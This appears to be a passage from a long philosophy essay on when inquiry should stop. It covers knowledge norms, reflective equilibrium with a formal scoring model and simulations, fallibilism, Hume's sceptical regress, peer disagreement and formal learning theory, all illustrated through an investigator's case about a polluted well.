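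Woodard answers that some checks pass the test. The scientists would want to use the electron microscope even assuming that dense bodies exist, because they are looking for independent confirmation. She concedes that, on some readings of the principle, there would be fewer cases where people rationally check what they know. But the principle also creates a problem for the knowledge account, because it makes what Evelyn knows depend on how bad a mistake would be and how long the file takes to read, and "stop when you know" then becomes hard to distinguish from "stop when checking isn't worth it".

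Haziza accepts that Evelyn knows and is inquiring, and gives up the norm instead. A person, Haziza argues, can reasonably pursue a goal they have already reached. Suppose Ann asks her roommate Beth to wake her at seven for a job interview. Beth knocks at seven, not realizing that Ann woke up two minutes earlier. Beth is still acting sensibly, and her aim is still to wake Ann. Similarly, a driver who isn't sure whether the car locked may press the button again. Haziza thinks Evelyn is making sure that she knows which kidney it is, and that she does this because she wants to know. So inquiry can aim at knowledge even when the inquirer already has it.

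This defends Kelp's aim against the counterexample but makes it less useful for deciding when to stop. If people can reasonably keep pursuing knowledge after they have it, having it does not mean they should stop. They stop when they are sure enough that they have it, and Haziza leaves open how sure that is.

Some philosophers give inquiry a different aim. Archer (2021) argues in *The Aim of Inquiry* that inquirers aim to improve their epistemic standing on the question, and Bob Beddor argues that if knowledge falls short of certainty, inquiry aims to make our credences as valuable as possible. Both views make sense of the surgeon's case. But almost anyone's standing on almost any question could be better, so on these views an inquirer will usually need another reason to stop, such as the time and effort that continuing would take.

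### Delayed epistemic gratification

Willard-Kyle accepts the norm against wondering about what one knows. He rejects the rule that anyone who takes up a question ought to close it if, and only if, they would then know the answer. He agrees that people should close a question only if they would thereby know the answer, but denies that they must close it as soon as they could know the answer by doing so.

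He compares inquiry with studying for an exam. A law student should study at least until she can pass, but if she wants an A, she can reasonably study longer. No single grade is the right stopping point for every student, because that depends partly on what each is trying to achieve. Likewise, inquirers should continue at least until they have knowledge, but they may set a higher standard, such as knowing with extra justification or understanding the matter well enough to explain it.

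In one of his cases, a detective has gone through nineteen of twenty bins of evidence and already has enough to know that the suspect is innocent. She would settle on that answer if there were no twentieth bin, but she keeps wondering until she has looked inside it. In another case, a man tells his companion Coco that the bird across the garden is a cuckoo. He is right, and she could know it by taking his word. But Coco has recently become a keen birdwatcher, so she fetches her binoculars and a field guide before she agrees.

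Coco and the detective delay believing in order to end up with something better than bare knowledge, which is why Willard-Kyle speaks of delayed gratification. Because he accepts the norm, he thinks they have to remain ignorant while they continue to wonder. Sometimes it is worth remaining ignorant for that long.

One objection is that Coco is now asking a different question, whether she *knows* that the bird is a cuckoo. Willard-Kyle replies that she is interested in birds and not in her own achievements, which is why she reaches for a field guide and not a book on the theory of knowledge. Another objection is that the detective's thoroughness is only a professional duty. Willard-Kyle answers that detectives have this duty because thoroughness is a good way to find things out.

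The argument applies equally to rules that replace knowledge with truth or with fit to the evidence, as long as the standard falls short of certainty. If the argument is right, no such standard separates the questions people must close from those they may keep open. People can still aim too high. Willard-Kyle admits it would be bizarre to kick the tyres of a parked car to rule out a clever replica, but he has no full theory of which ambitions are reasonable. He therefore leaves the knowledge account with a minimum standard but no general maximum.

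### Is this a rule about thinking or about acting?

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of mistake a person makes by inquiring for too long or too little. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that it is an epistemic mistake, the same general kind as believing something on poor evidence. ("Zetetic" means having to do with inquiry.) She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. To count correctly, she has to ignore nearly everything she could learn from the crowd around her. She ought to do so under a plausible principle of inquiry, that anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the steps necessary to answer it. Yet traditional epistemology permits people to form any belief for which they have excellent evidence, at any time. If both principles are epistemic, then epistemology both permits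 and forbids her to form beliefs about the passers-by. Friedman prefers to resolve this conflict by rebuilding epistemology on norms of inquiry.

Falbo thinks the conflict is the familiar one between having good evidence for something and having good reason to do something. A gardener who wants a lush vegetable patch ought to water it, but this is ordinary practical advice, not a special kind of horticultural obligation. Advice about how to find things out is practical in the same way. Otherwise, as the philosopher Sophie Horowitz has pointed out, hungry inquirers would have an epistemic obligation to eat a sandwich, since they think better after lunch.

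One reply draws on Kelp's comparison with chess. The rules of chess never tell a player to eat, even if eating would improve their game, so perhaps the norms of inquiry don't either. Falbo answers that people designed chess and wrote its rules, whereas inquiry is a natural practice without a rulebook. Many other activities also have constitutive aims, but few people would accept that Pokémon has its own kind of obligation. Falbo also objects in *The Zetetic* that many beliefs don't come from inquiry, such as a sleeper's belief that there was a loud noise when a bang wakes them.

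Her most serious objection concerns a scientist named Enzo, whose colleagues dislike him and make it obvious. He works far better if he believes that they adore him. If the rules for belief came from whatever helps inquiry, they could favour his concluding that he is popular, even though his evidence plainly contradicts it. Kelp can reply that wishful thinking is not an ability that leads to knowledge, so it can't justify a belief. But that reply depends on the account of constitutive aims that Falbo rejects.

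Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, goes further and denies that anyone has an epistemic duty to open or close a question. Following Thomas Kelly, Thorstad observes that a person can investigate whether God exists because they want to go to heaven, but can't believe that God exists on that basis. Inquiry is an activity, so the reasons for or against it include how much time and effort it takes and how much the answer matters. Thorstad concludes only that norms of inquiry are not a special epistemic kind, not that they are false or unimportant.

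The practical view is more convincing about gathering evidence. It explains why the price of a test and the danger of a mistake affect whether an investigator should run the test, without letting them affect what the investigator should believe about the result. Friedman's point about the stove might still hold, because she objects to an unjustified suspension of judgment, and even traditional epistemologists assess attitudes of that kind. But it holds only if checking requires suspending judgment, which Woodard denies.

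### Applying the view to the well

Suppose the investigator is at 0.70 and can't afford another test. On the cost-based account, she is right to stop. On the knowledge account, she still hasn't properly closed the question, because she doesn't know who polluted the well. Willard-Kyle would say that if she stops wondering without settling on an answer, she has abandoned the inquiry. She can still recommend a new water supply, but she should record the cause as unresolved. An advantage of the knowledge account is that it distinguishes between stopping tests because the money ran out and stopping because she found the answer, which matters to the factory's owner.

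Now suppose that four fingerprint tests point to the factory and its own maintenance log records the leak. She knows the factory is responsible. She may reasonably compare the log with the laboratory report once more before she signs, but if she keeps ordering tests because she feels nervous, Friedman's criticism will soon apply to her. When the laboratory writes about mislabelled vials, she should read the letter. A norm against further inquiry does not entitle her to conclude that, because she knows the factory is guilty, any evidence to the contrary must be misleading. That reasoning is behind Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox. The letter may also remove the justification on which her knowledge depended, which would reopen the question.

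The account's weak point is that an investigator who wrongly thinks she knows the answer will stop just as firmly. In Friedman's own analysis, people settle a question by believing an answer, whether or not they know it. If the vials had been swapped and the log forged, the investigator would still think she had found the answer, and would put the file away at the same moment. Friedman's suggestion about being fully aware that one knows doesn't help this investigator, because she would think she had that awareness. Friedman also can't define the awareness as a further piece of knowledge because, as she says, people can fail to notice that they have that too.

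A defender could fairly reply that knowledge is the standard for closing a question well, even if people misjudge whether they have met it. But someone deciding whether to stop needs a rule she can apply. Weatherson discusses one kind of rule, always checking in certain situations, such as trying the door whenever you close it, without first asking whether you already know it is locked. Suppose a surgeon is convinced that she knows the correct side in a thousand operations and is wrong in two. If she checks only when she thinks she doesn't know, she will check none of the files and operate on the wrong side twice. If she checks every file, 998 checks will only confirm what she already knew, but she will catch both mistakes before operating.

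## Stop when principles and judgments fit together

People can't always tell whether they know an answer, but they can check their beliefs for conflicts. Some philosophers think a person can stop working on a question once their general principles agree with their judgments about particular cases, a state called reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea of this state in the 1950s for rules of logic, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking this equilibrium is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

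Goodman asked how anyone could justify a rule of inference, since any argument for the rule would itself rely on such rules. He answered that a rule is justified if it fits the particular inferences we accept, and an inference is justified if it fits our rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up.

Moral questions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the investigator has shown that the factory polluted the well, and the village council asks her who should pay for a new water supply. She cannot test her answer in a laboratory. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment in some way.

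### Who should pay for the water?

Rawls's method starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. The investigator has three such judgments. The factory should pay, because its managers ignored a leak to save money. A poor farmer should not pay for the damage after lightning split his sound slurry tank and the slurry fouled a stream. A mining company should pay the village below its waste dam, which was well built but collapsed in an earthquake.

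She first tries the principle that whoever causes damage should pay for it. This fits her judgments about the factory and the mine, but it also implies that the farmer should pay. She is more confident that the farmer shouldn't pay than she is in the principle, so she limits the principle to damage that people cause through carelessness.

In the second round, the mining company owes nothing under the new principle, since it built its dam well. She can't accept that, because the company made its profits by putting the village in danger. She tries a third principle, that anyone who puts others at risk for their own gain should pay if the harm occurs. But the farmer also stored slurry for gain, so he would have to pay too. This time she changes her judgment. She realizes that she had pitied the farmer for being poor, and that his poverty is a reason to help him with the bill but not to leave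 it with his neighbours. Her principle now fits all three cases, and she can stop.

So far, this is a narrow equilibrium, which does little more than tidy up the judgments a person started with. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, an idea Norman Daniels developed further. To reach one, the investigator would also have to consider rival principles, such as that whoever can best afford to pay should do so, and the arguments for and against each. She would also need to check her view against background theories, including economic theories about whether liability makes companies more careful.

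Daniels added that background theories must have some support of their own. If the investigator believes that liability makes companies careful only because she already wants them to pay, the economic theory adds nothing to her case, because she would be counting one judgment twice.

### A formal model

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this description into a model that a computer can run. The model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their denials, with the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, which may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them.

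Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

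Sentence 4 implies 1 and 3 and contradicts 2. The person in the example starts out accepting 1, 2 and 3.

Beisbart and colleagues score her position on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. In the formulas, N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting denials, so N is 4 here.

- Account is how closely her commitments match the content of her theory. It equals 1 − (D/N)². D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she hasn't taken a view on.
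- Systematicity is how much the theory covers with how few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- Faithfulness is how far she has kept her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number she has dropped or now denies.

The achievement function combines these into an overall score:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness,

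where the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. The person alternates between two steps. She keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

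The table gives the scores for four positions she might occupy. Freivogel uses the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The last column gives the scores with more weight on account and less on systematicity.

| Commitments | Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score at 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.926 |
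| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| 1, not 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 1, 2, 3, not 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.950 |

With Freivogel's weights, the best theory for the agent's initial commitments is sentence 4 alone, which scores 0.942. She then adjusts her commitments to fit it, which raises the score to 0.994, and after that neither step changes anything. She starts out thinking the bystander may divert the trolley and ends up thinking he may not, because one sweeping principle is simpler than three separate judgments.

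### Stopping is not the same as reaching the best position

With the second set of weights, her best first theory is now a list of her three judgments, which scores 0.946. This theory implies that sentence 4 is false, so she accepts that too and reaches 0.950. She stops there because she can't raise the score by changing only her theory or only her commitments. The position in the third row scores 0.994 with the same weights, but to reach it she would have to change both at once, and the process changes only one at a time.

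Beisbart and colleagues call the position where the process stops a fixed point, and the position with the highest possible score a global optimum. In this example, the two positions lead to opposite answers about the bystander. They require a full equilibrium to be a global optimum in which the commitments also match the theory's content exactly.

They prove that the process always reaches a fixed point. The person changes her position only when doing so raises her score, so she can never return to a position she has left. Because the list of sentences is finite, so is the number of positions, and she must eventually run out of improvements.

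They also tested how good the fixed points were. In 500 simulations with random initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points were global optima, and 75% of those were full equilibria. In another 500, which used four fixed sets of initial commitments and varied the weights, the figures were 88% and 65%. So about 71% of the first 500 runs ended in a full equilibrium, and about 57% of the second 500. All of these simulations used one small network of seven sentences.

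*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) examined the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. All four were good at removing inconsistencies, but full equilibria made up a "rather low" share of both the fixed points and the global optima. Whether a model reached global optima depended so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which model performed best. The 95% figure is therefore not a success rate for the method as a whole.

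A person who finds that her theory and judgments fit together can be fairly sure she has reached something like a fixed point, because she has looked for ways to improve them and found none. But she can't easily tell whether it is the best position available, because there are so many to compare. Seven sentences allow 2,186 different sets of commitments, leaving out those that contain both a sentence and its denial, and twenty sentences allow nearly 3.5 billion.

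The proof also gives people a reason not to treat equilibrium as a sign that they have found the answer. The process halts whatever commitments a person starts with, so its halting is no evidence that those commitments were good.

### Would the same person end up in the same place twice?

Rawls admitted that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that where someone ends up might depend on the course of their reflection, which is called path dependence. Beisbart and colleagues give an example in which a person starts with five judgments and finds two attractive but incompatible principles, one that fits the first three judgments and one that fits the last three. The two tie, so she picks one at random. Depending on her choice, she gives up either the first two judgments or the last two, and in both cases she reaches a full equilibrium with the highest possible score.

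In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated ten agents who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. An agent's rule consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is how far a case may differ from the example and still fall under the rule. Agents have intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. If an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance, or move the central example.

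One such choice can matter a lot, as a version of the question about who should pay shows. Suppose the features are whether a polluter was careless, made a profit, had been warned, and broke a law. The investigator's central example is a careless, profitable polluter who ignored a warning but broke no law, and her rule is that anyone who differs from it in at most one feature must pay. She then meets a careful, profitable polluter who had been warned and broke a law. She feels sure that this polluter should pay, but the case differs from her example in two features.

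She could change her central example to a polluter with all four features, or to one with only two of them, a profit and a warning. No smaller change would bring the new case under her rule. Suppose the next polluter was careless, made a profit, and broke a law, but had no warning. This polluter should pay under the first new rule but not under the second. If she has no intuition about the case, she will follow whichever rule she happened to choose.

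Every agent in the simulations was certain to reach an equilibrium, but agents who started with different rules ended in nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same rule agreed more, though they diverged as they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another choice to make. They came close to agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features mattered most, and had the same habits for resolving conflicts. Even then agreement was not guaranteed, although two agents who share all this are much like one person thinking the question through twice.

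This model may exaggerate how much early choices matter. Its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, whereas the investigator changed her mind about the farmer. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification to guarantee that every agent would reach equilibrium.

Freivogel's simulations use the model of Beisbart and colleagues, which does allow people to reverse their judgments, and the results are more encouraging. According to *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), a single starting point fairly often leads to a single result, while people with different starting points reach the same result much more rarely. But their final views are closer together than their initial ones, and less often incompatible. Brun and colleagues also describe a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents tell each other how they have classified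 cases. The more the agents communicate, the more likely they are to agree.

Freivogel concludes that several positions can be justified to the same degree. If that is right, there is less reason to treat equilibrium as a discovery. If the investigator could equally well have concluded that the farmer should not pay, she has no more reason to believe her actual conclusion than that one. She can partly check for this by starting again with the cases in a different order, or with a different first principle. If she keeps reaching the same conclusion, she can at least rule out her starting principle and the order of the cases as the explanation.

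The danger also exists outside simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

### An unreasonable view can be in perfect equilibrium

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that the method places too few limits on the judgments people start with. Someone might calmly and confidently judge that killing people at random is morally required. If that person adjusts their principles and other judgments to fit, they could reach perfect equilibrium and still have an absurd view.

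One reply is that every method has this problem. A scientist who refuses to give up creationism can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon adds that we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that they are justified in believing the result. We can look at where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there.

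Defending the method this way means giving up the claim that equilibrium is enough to justify a belief. If we can fault someone in equilibrium for starting from unreasonable judgments, then their view needed more than internal fit to be justified.

Kelly and McGrath would have people begin only with judgments they are already justified in holding. Many defenders of the method reply that reflection is partly meant to settle what counts as justified, so nobody should settle it beforehand. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, suggest dealing with doubtful intuitions during the process by including a background theory of when intuitions are reliable. The investigator did something like this when she noticed that pity had affected her judgment of the farmer. But the person who believes in random killing might have an equally strange theory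 of reliability that fits that belief very well.

### Is the method too conservative?

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". The charge is fairest against narrow equilibrium. Rawls called people's initial convictions only "provisional fixed points", and Michael DePaul defends a radical version of the method in which someone may undergo a moral conversion and abandon most of their earlier beliefs. Knight agrees with DePaul, and thinks people should also seek out experiences that might correct their biases, such as films about lives very different from their own.

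In the formal model's trolley example, once the person has adopted sentence 4 as her theory, she gives up her judgment about the bystander if account has more weight than faithfulness, and keeps it if faithfulness has more. The user chooses these weights, and so decides how conservative or radical the method is.

This protects it from Brandt's charge, but someone has to choose the weights. If faithfulness counts for little, a simple theory can override correct judgments. Catherine Elgin argues that initial judgments need some priority because a person can make almost any set of beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. The model doesn't determine how much priority they should get.

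It also matters which judgments a person starts with. Rawls allowed people to discard judgments held with little confidence. Knight imagines someone choosing between two principles by their verdicts on the same ten cases. This person agrees with all ten of the first principle's verdicts, but only weakly, and with just one of the second's, but with complete confidence. If she discards her weak judgments at the start, the second principle wins by one case to none. Knight would include all the judgments and let the person decide how much each one counts.

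### A new argument can upset any equilibrium

Rawls's ideal was for people to consider every principle that might plausibly fit their judgments, together with all the relevant arguments. He doubted that anyone could do this. Every actual equilibrium therefore leaves out some principles or arguments, and considering one of them might disturb it.

Suppose the person in the trolley example has settled on sentence 4, and someone then suggests a fifth sentence: people may redirect an existing danger towards fewer people but must not create a new one. This sentence implies all three of her initial judgments. If she had known about it from the start, she would have adopted it as her theory, kept all three judgments, and reached a perfect score of 1.

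But under the model's rules, she now rejects it. She has already given up her judgment about the bystander, so the new principle conflicts with two of her current commitments, and sentence 4 still fits them better. She stops again with a score of 0.996. Someone with the same weights and initial judgments who heard the principle a little earlier would reach the opposite conclusion about the bystander.

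An equilibrium can therefore be too stable as well as too fragile. A new argument that should upset it may fail to do so because the person tests the argument against judgments she has already adjusted to fit her old theory. To test the argument fairly, she should go back to the judgments she started with, including those she gave up, which is easier if she has kept a record of them.

### Can someone in equilibrium claim to be right?

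When the investigator's principle fits her three judgments, she has good reason to stop for now. She has dealt with every conflict she knows of, and she can give the council advice that treats similar cases alike. If nobody has raised a new case or principle, going over the same three again is unlikely to help. Beisbart and Brun think the most defensible version of the method aims at a kind of justification suited to understanding a subject. The investigator now understands her own view better than when she started.

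Whether she can also claim to be right depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths. Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" and said it did not assume that such truths exist. If there are none, a well-examined view that fits together may be all anyone can ask for. If there are, the investigator needs some reason to think her initial judgments were tracking them, because agreement among her beliefs alone doesn't show this. Similarly, an AI agent's notes may agree because they all repeat one early mistake.

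She can still be more confident in some parts of her view than in others. All three principles she tried required the factory to pay, so that conclusion didn't depend on which one she chose. Her verdict on the farmer changed with the principle, and she accepted the last change partly because it made everything fit. She can recommend that the council send the factory a bill, but if the farmer's lawyer asks for a hearing, she should be more willing to reconsider her verdict on the farmer.

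## Never stop for good: the case from one's own fallibility

If the farmer's lawyer might raise a point that the investigator has missed, someone else might do the same on any question she has closed. Fallibilists therefore think she should keep every conclusion open to revision, however finished it looks, because people make mistakes without noticing them. A fallibilist can still stop testing, put the file away and act on the answer, but she may not decide in advance that nothing could change her mind.

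Conditionalization gives this view some formal support, because it never changes a credence of exactly 1 or 0. Suppose the investigator is 0.999 confident that the factory is guilty, and she orders more fingerprint tests, which are right 80% of the time. Five results in the factory's favour would lower her confidence to just below 0.50. If she had started at 1, no number of such results would lower it. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the statistician Dennis Lindley recommended keeping 1 and 0 for logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

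### How errors build up in a long argument

Suppose the investigator argues for the factory's guilt in 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being sound. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. She has probably made a mistake somewhere, even though she was right to be nearly certain of each step.

A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, so 37% is not the chance that hers is true. Suppose flawed arguments about the well reach the right verdict half the time. Then arguments like hers reach the right verdict in 68% of cases (37% plus half of 63%) and the wrong one in 32%. An argument that ends in guilt is therefore about 2.2 times as probable if the factory is guilty as if it is innocent. For a positive result from her original laboratory test, that ratio was 2.7. Her 100 steps would settle the matter if she knew they were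 all sound. Because she doesn't, they are slightly weaker evidence than one unreliable test, and should raise her probability that the factory is guilty from 0.70 to 0.83.

If the same kind of argument had led her to a verdict she had thought only 1% likely, it should have raised her credence to about 2%, because a mistake somewhere in the chain would be a much better explanation for her conclusion.

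The 37% also depends on the mistakes being independent. If she makes them only when she is exhausted, they will cluster in a few bad arguments, and the chance that this one has no mistakes could be as high as 99%. She may also have more than one argument. If five separate 100-step arguments support the same verdict, and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is entirely sound is 90%.

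Checking helps too. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume observes that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve it, and most of all when the learned world agrees. Suppose a colleague catches nine in ten of the investigator's mistakes, and the investigator fixes them. The chance of an error in each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 steps are sound rises to 90%. A second colleague who catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes would raise it to 99%.

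But colleagues often miss the same things. If half of her mistakes come from a formula that everyone in her office learned wrongly, no number of checks by them can raise the chance above 61%. She would do better to ask one outsider. She also needs to check arguments on both sides equally hard, because if she checks only the ones she dislikes, she will find flaws only in those.

### Hume's regress

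Hume goes on to argue that anyone who takes their own fallibility seriously enough will end up believing nothing. Suppose the investigator is 0.90 confident that the factory is guilty. She remembers being wrong before and lowers her confidence a little. But her estimate of her own reliability comes from the same fallible mind, so she must allow for an error in that estimate, then for an error in the allowance, and so on forever. Hume thinks each new doubt weakens the original belief, and that nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so the process ends in "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

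Philosophers long gave this argument little credit. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, Thomas Reid attacked it in the eighteenth century, though he agreed that reason cannot be defended by reason, and David Stove later called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Peter Millican reports in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that it has recently attracted many defenders, though he is not one of them.

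One problem with the argument is that an endless series of reductions can leave most of the investigator's confidence intact if the reductions shrink quickly enough. If she loses 0.10 in the first round, 0.01 in the second, 0.001 in the third, and so on, her confidence never falls below 0.78.

A further objection is that the later doubts need not lower her confidence. Suppose she thinks she is right in 90% of cases like this one, and then admits that the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The average is still 90%, so she should stay at 0.90. The martingale property generalizes this point. If she could predict that another round of reflection would lower her credence, she should lower it now, and she could then no longer predict a change from later rounds.

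If every judgment in Hume's series carries the same independent risk of error, the chance that all of them are correct does fall towards zero as the series grows, just as the chance that every step is sound falls as an argument gets longer. But the factory can be guilty even if the investigator has misjudged her own reliability at the ninth level.

Millican regards the objection about probability as less fundamental than the objection that reason does not oblige anyone to keep repeating the exercise. This seems right. Someone who has looked up how often she has been wrong, and adjusted for it, does not have to adjust again unless she has a particular reason to think the adjustment is faulty.

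Hume didn't accept the sceptical conclusion either. He thought that nobody ever had, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After we have judged our own judgments once or twice, the reasoning becomes strained and stops influencing us, and we go on believing roughly what we believed before. Hume took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. His account explains why people keep their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to them.

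His first step survives all these objections. He says we should compare the times our understanding was wrong with the times it was right, and use that history to check our present judgment. A person who does this once, with good records, has gone a long way towards being calibrated.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

A track record is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself. Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, describes Lorenzo, who finishes some logic puzzles and then learns that the experimenters had drugged his coffee. The drug impairs the reasoning of 80% of people but leaves them feeling clear-headed. Suppose the puzzles have yes-or-no answers, and that Lorenzo normally gets 95% of them right but people affected by the drug get only 50% right. Then he should be about 59% confident in each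 answer, however obvious it seems, even though he may have solved every puzzle correctly.

Other people's opinions can be higher-order evidence too. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you and your friend Frankie split a restaurant bill and each work out the shares in your head. You get $32 and she gets $37. You have both seen the bill, and you know she is exactly as good at arithmetic as you are, so philosophers would call her your epistemic peer. In fact you are right. How confident should you be in your answer of $32?

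Conciliationists, including Christensen and Adam Elga, think you should become much less confident in your answer. Suppose you and Frankie each get such sums right 90% of the time and never get the same wrong answer. Before comparing results, you should be 90% confident in yours. Once you find that you disagree, there is a 47% chance that you are right, a 47% chance that Frankie is, and a 5% chance that neither is. If she had also got $32, you could have been almost certain of it. It would be odd to count her agreement as a check on your work but ignore her disagreement.

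Defenders of the steadfast view, such as Thomas Kelly in his early work on disagreement, think you may keep your belief. The figures on the bill entail that the answer is $32, and Frankie's mistake doesn't change that. If you worked it out correctly, you have an excellent reason for your answer, while hers rests on an error.

But Frankie could say the same. A rule that lets whoever reasoned correctly stay confident doesn't help two people who both think they did, because if both try to follow it, the one who made the mistake will stay confident too. The knowledge account of stopping had the same weakness. The steadfast view may be right about which answer the bill supports, but conciliationism is better advice for a person who can't tell who made the mistake.

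Conciliationism has problems too. Many philosophers reject it, so its defenders seem obliged to lower their confidence in it. Simple averaging also gives results that depend on the order in which people meet. Someone with 0.90 confidence in a claim who averages with a peer at 0.50, and then with one at 0.10, ends at 0.40, but meeting them in the opposite order gives 0.50. People can avoid this by treating each opinion as evidence and weighting it by the person's reliability, which gives the same answer in either order if the opinions are independent. This also explains why you needn't lower your confidence much if Frankie announces a share larger than the whole bill. Good arithmeticians rarely make that mistake, so you have reason to think she is joking or unwell.

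### Should disagreement lead to more inquiry?

The obvious thing to do in the restaurant is add up the bill again. Some philosophers think this is the main lesson of higher-order evidence. Michele Palmira argues that you have a duty to double-check whenever such evidence is strong enough. On Palmira's view, this duty is why you should give up your belief, since you can't treat a question as settled while you are obliged to check it.

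Julia Staffel distinguishes between terminal attitudes, which people form when they finish deliberating, and transitional attitudes, which keep track of their progress so far. In one of Staffel's examples, a detective is 90% confident early in a case that Fred is the murderer. After going through the same evidence more carefully, she sees that someone has framed him, and her confidence falls to 2%. Her initial confidence was a reasonable transitional attitude, but she would have been wrong to arrest Fred because of it. Staffel thinks that Frankie's disagreement turns your settled belief about the bill back into a transitional attitude.

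Falbo objects that Palmira has the explanation backwards, and that you want to check the bill because your belief has lost its justification. To show this, she imagines that a fire breaks out just after Frankie speaks. Everyone escapes, the bill burns, and nobody has to pay. You no longer have any reason to redo the sum, but you still shouldn't be confident that your share was $32.

In another case, which Falbo takes from Elga, a pilot has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that damages reasoning while leaving people sure of themselves. She should lose confidence in her calculation, but repeating it at the same altitude would be pointless, so she should land somewhere nearer.

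If Falbo is right, admitting that you may be wrong doesn't commit you to inquiring forever. Higher-order evidence affects how confident you should be now. Whether to spend more time on the question depends on how much the answer matters and whether you are currently able to find it.

### Reaching the truth without being able to announce it

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, offers a different argument for staying open. It studies which rules for guessing are sure to reach the truth eventually. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces this way of judging methods back to the philosopher C. S. Peirce.

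Suppose someone wants to know whether all swans are white. She looks at swans one at a time and will eventually see a black one if any exist. She guesses "all swans are white" until she sees a black swan, and "not all swans are white" from then on. If there are no black swans, she is right from the start and never changes her mind. If the first black swan is the ten-thousandth swan she sees, her first 9,999 guesses are wrong and all her later ones are right. In both cases, she settles on the truth after at most one change of mind.

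But if all swans really are white, she can never announce that she has finished. If she closed the question after a million white swans, or any larger number, the next swan could be black and her answer would be wrong. She can announce the answer only if it is "not all swans are white", because a single black swan proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer.

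The same thing happens with thought alone. Putnam, in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, asked what a procedure could decide if it could change its answer a finite number of times. Take the question of whether a computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always answer it correctly and stop. But one can start the program, answer "it will never finish", and change the answer if it finishes. This procedure always ends up with the right answer, but for programs that run forever it never indicates that its answer is final.

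This argument also counts against a common form of humility. If all swans are white, an observer who refuses to say so because the next one might be black will never give the right answer. Kevin Kelly, one of the theory's main developers, argues that no method could find the truth with a guarantee against error, and that this justifies changing one's mind as experience grows. On this view, people should commit to answers and remain willing to abandon them.

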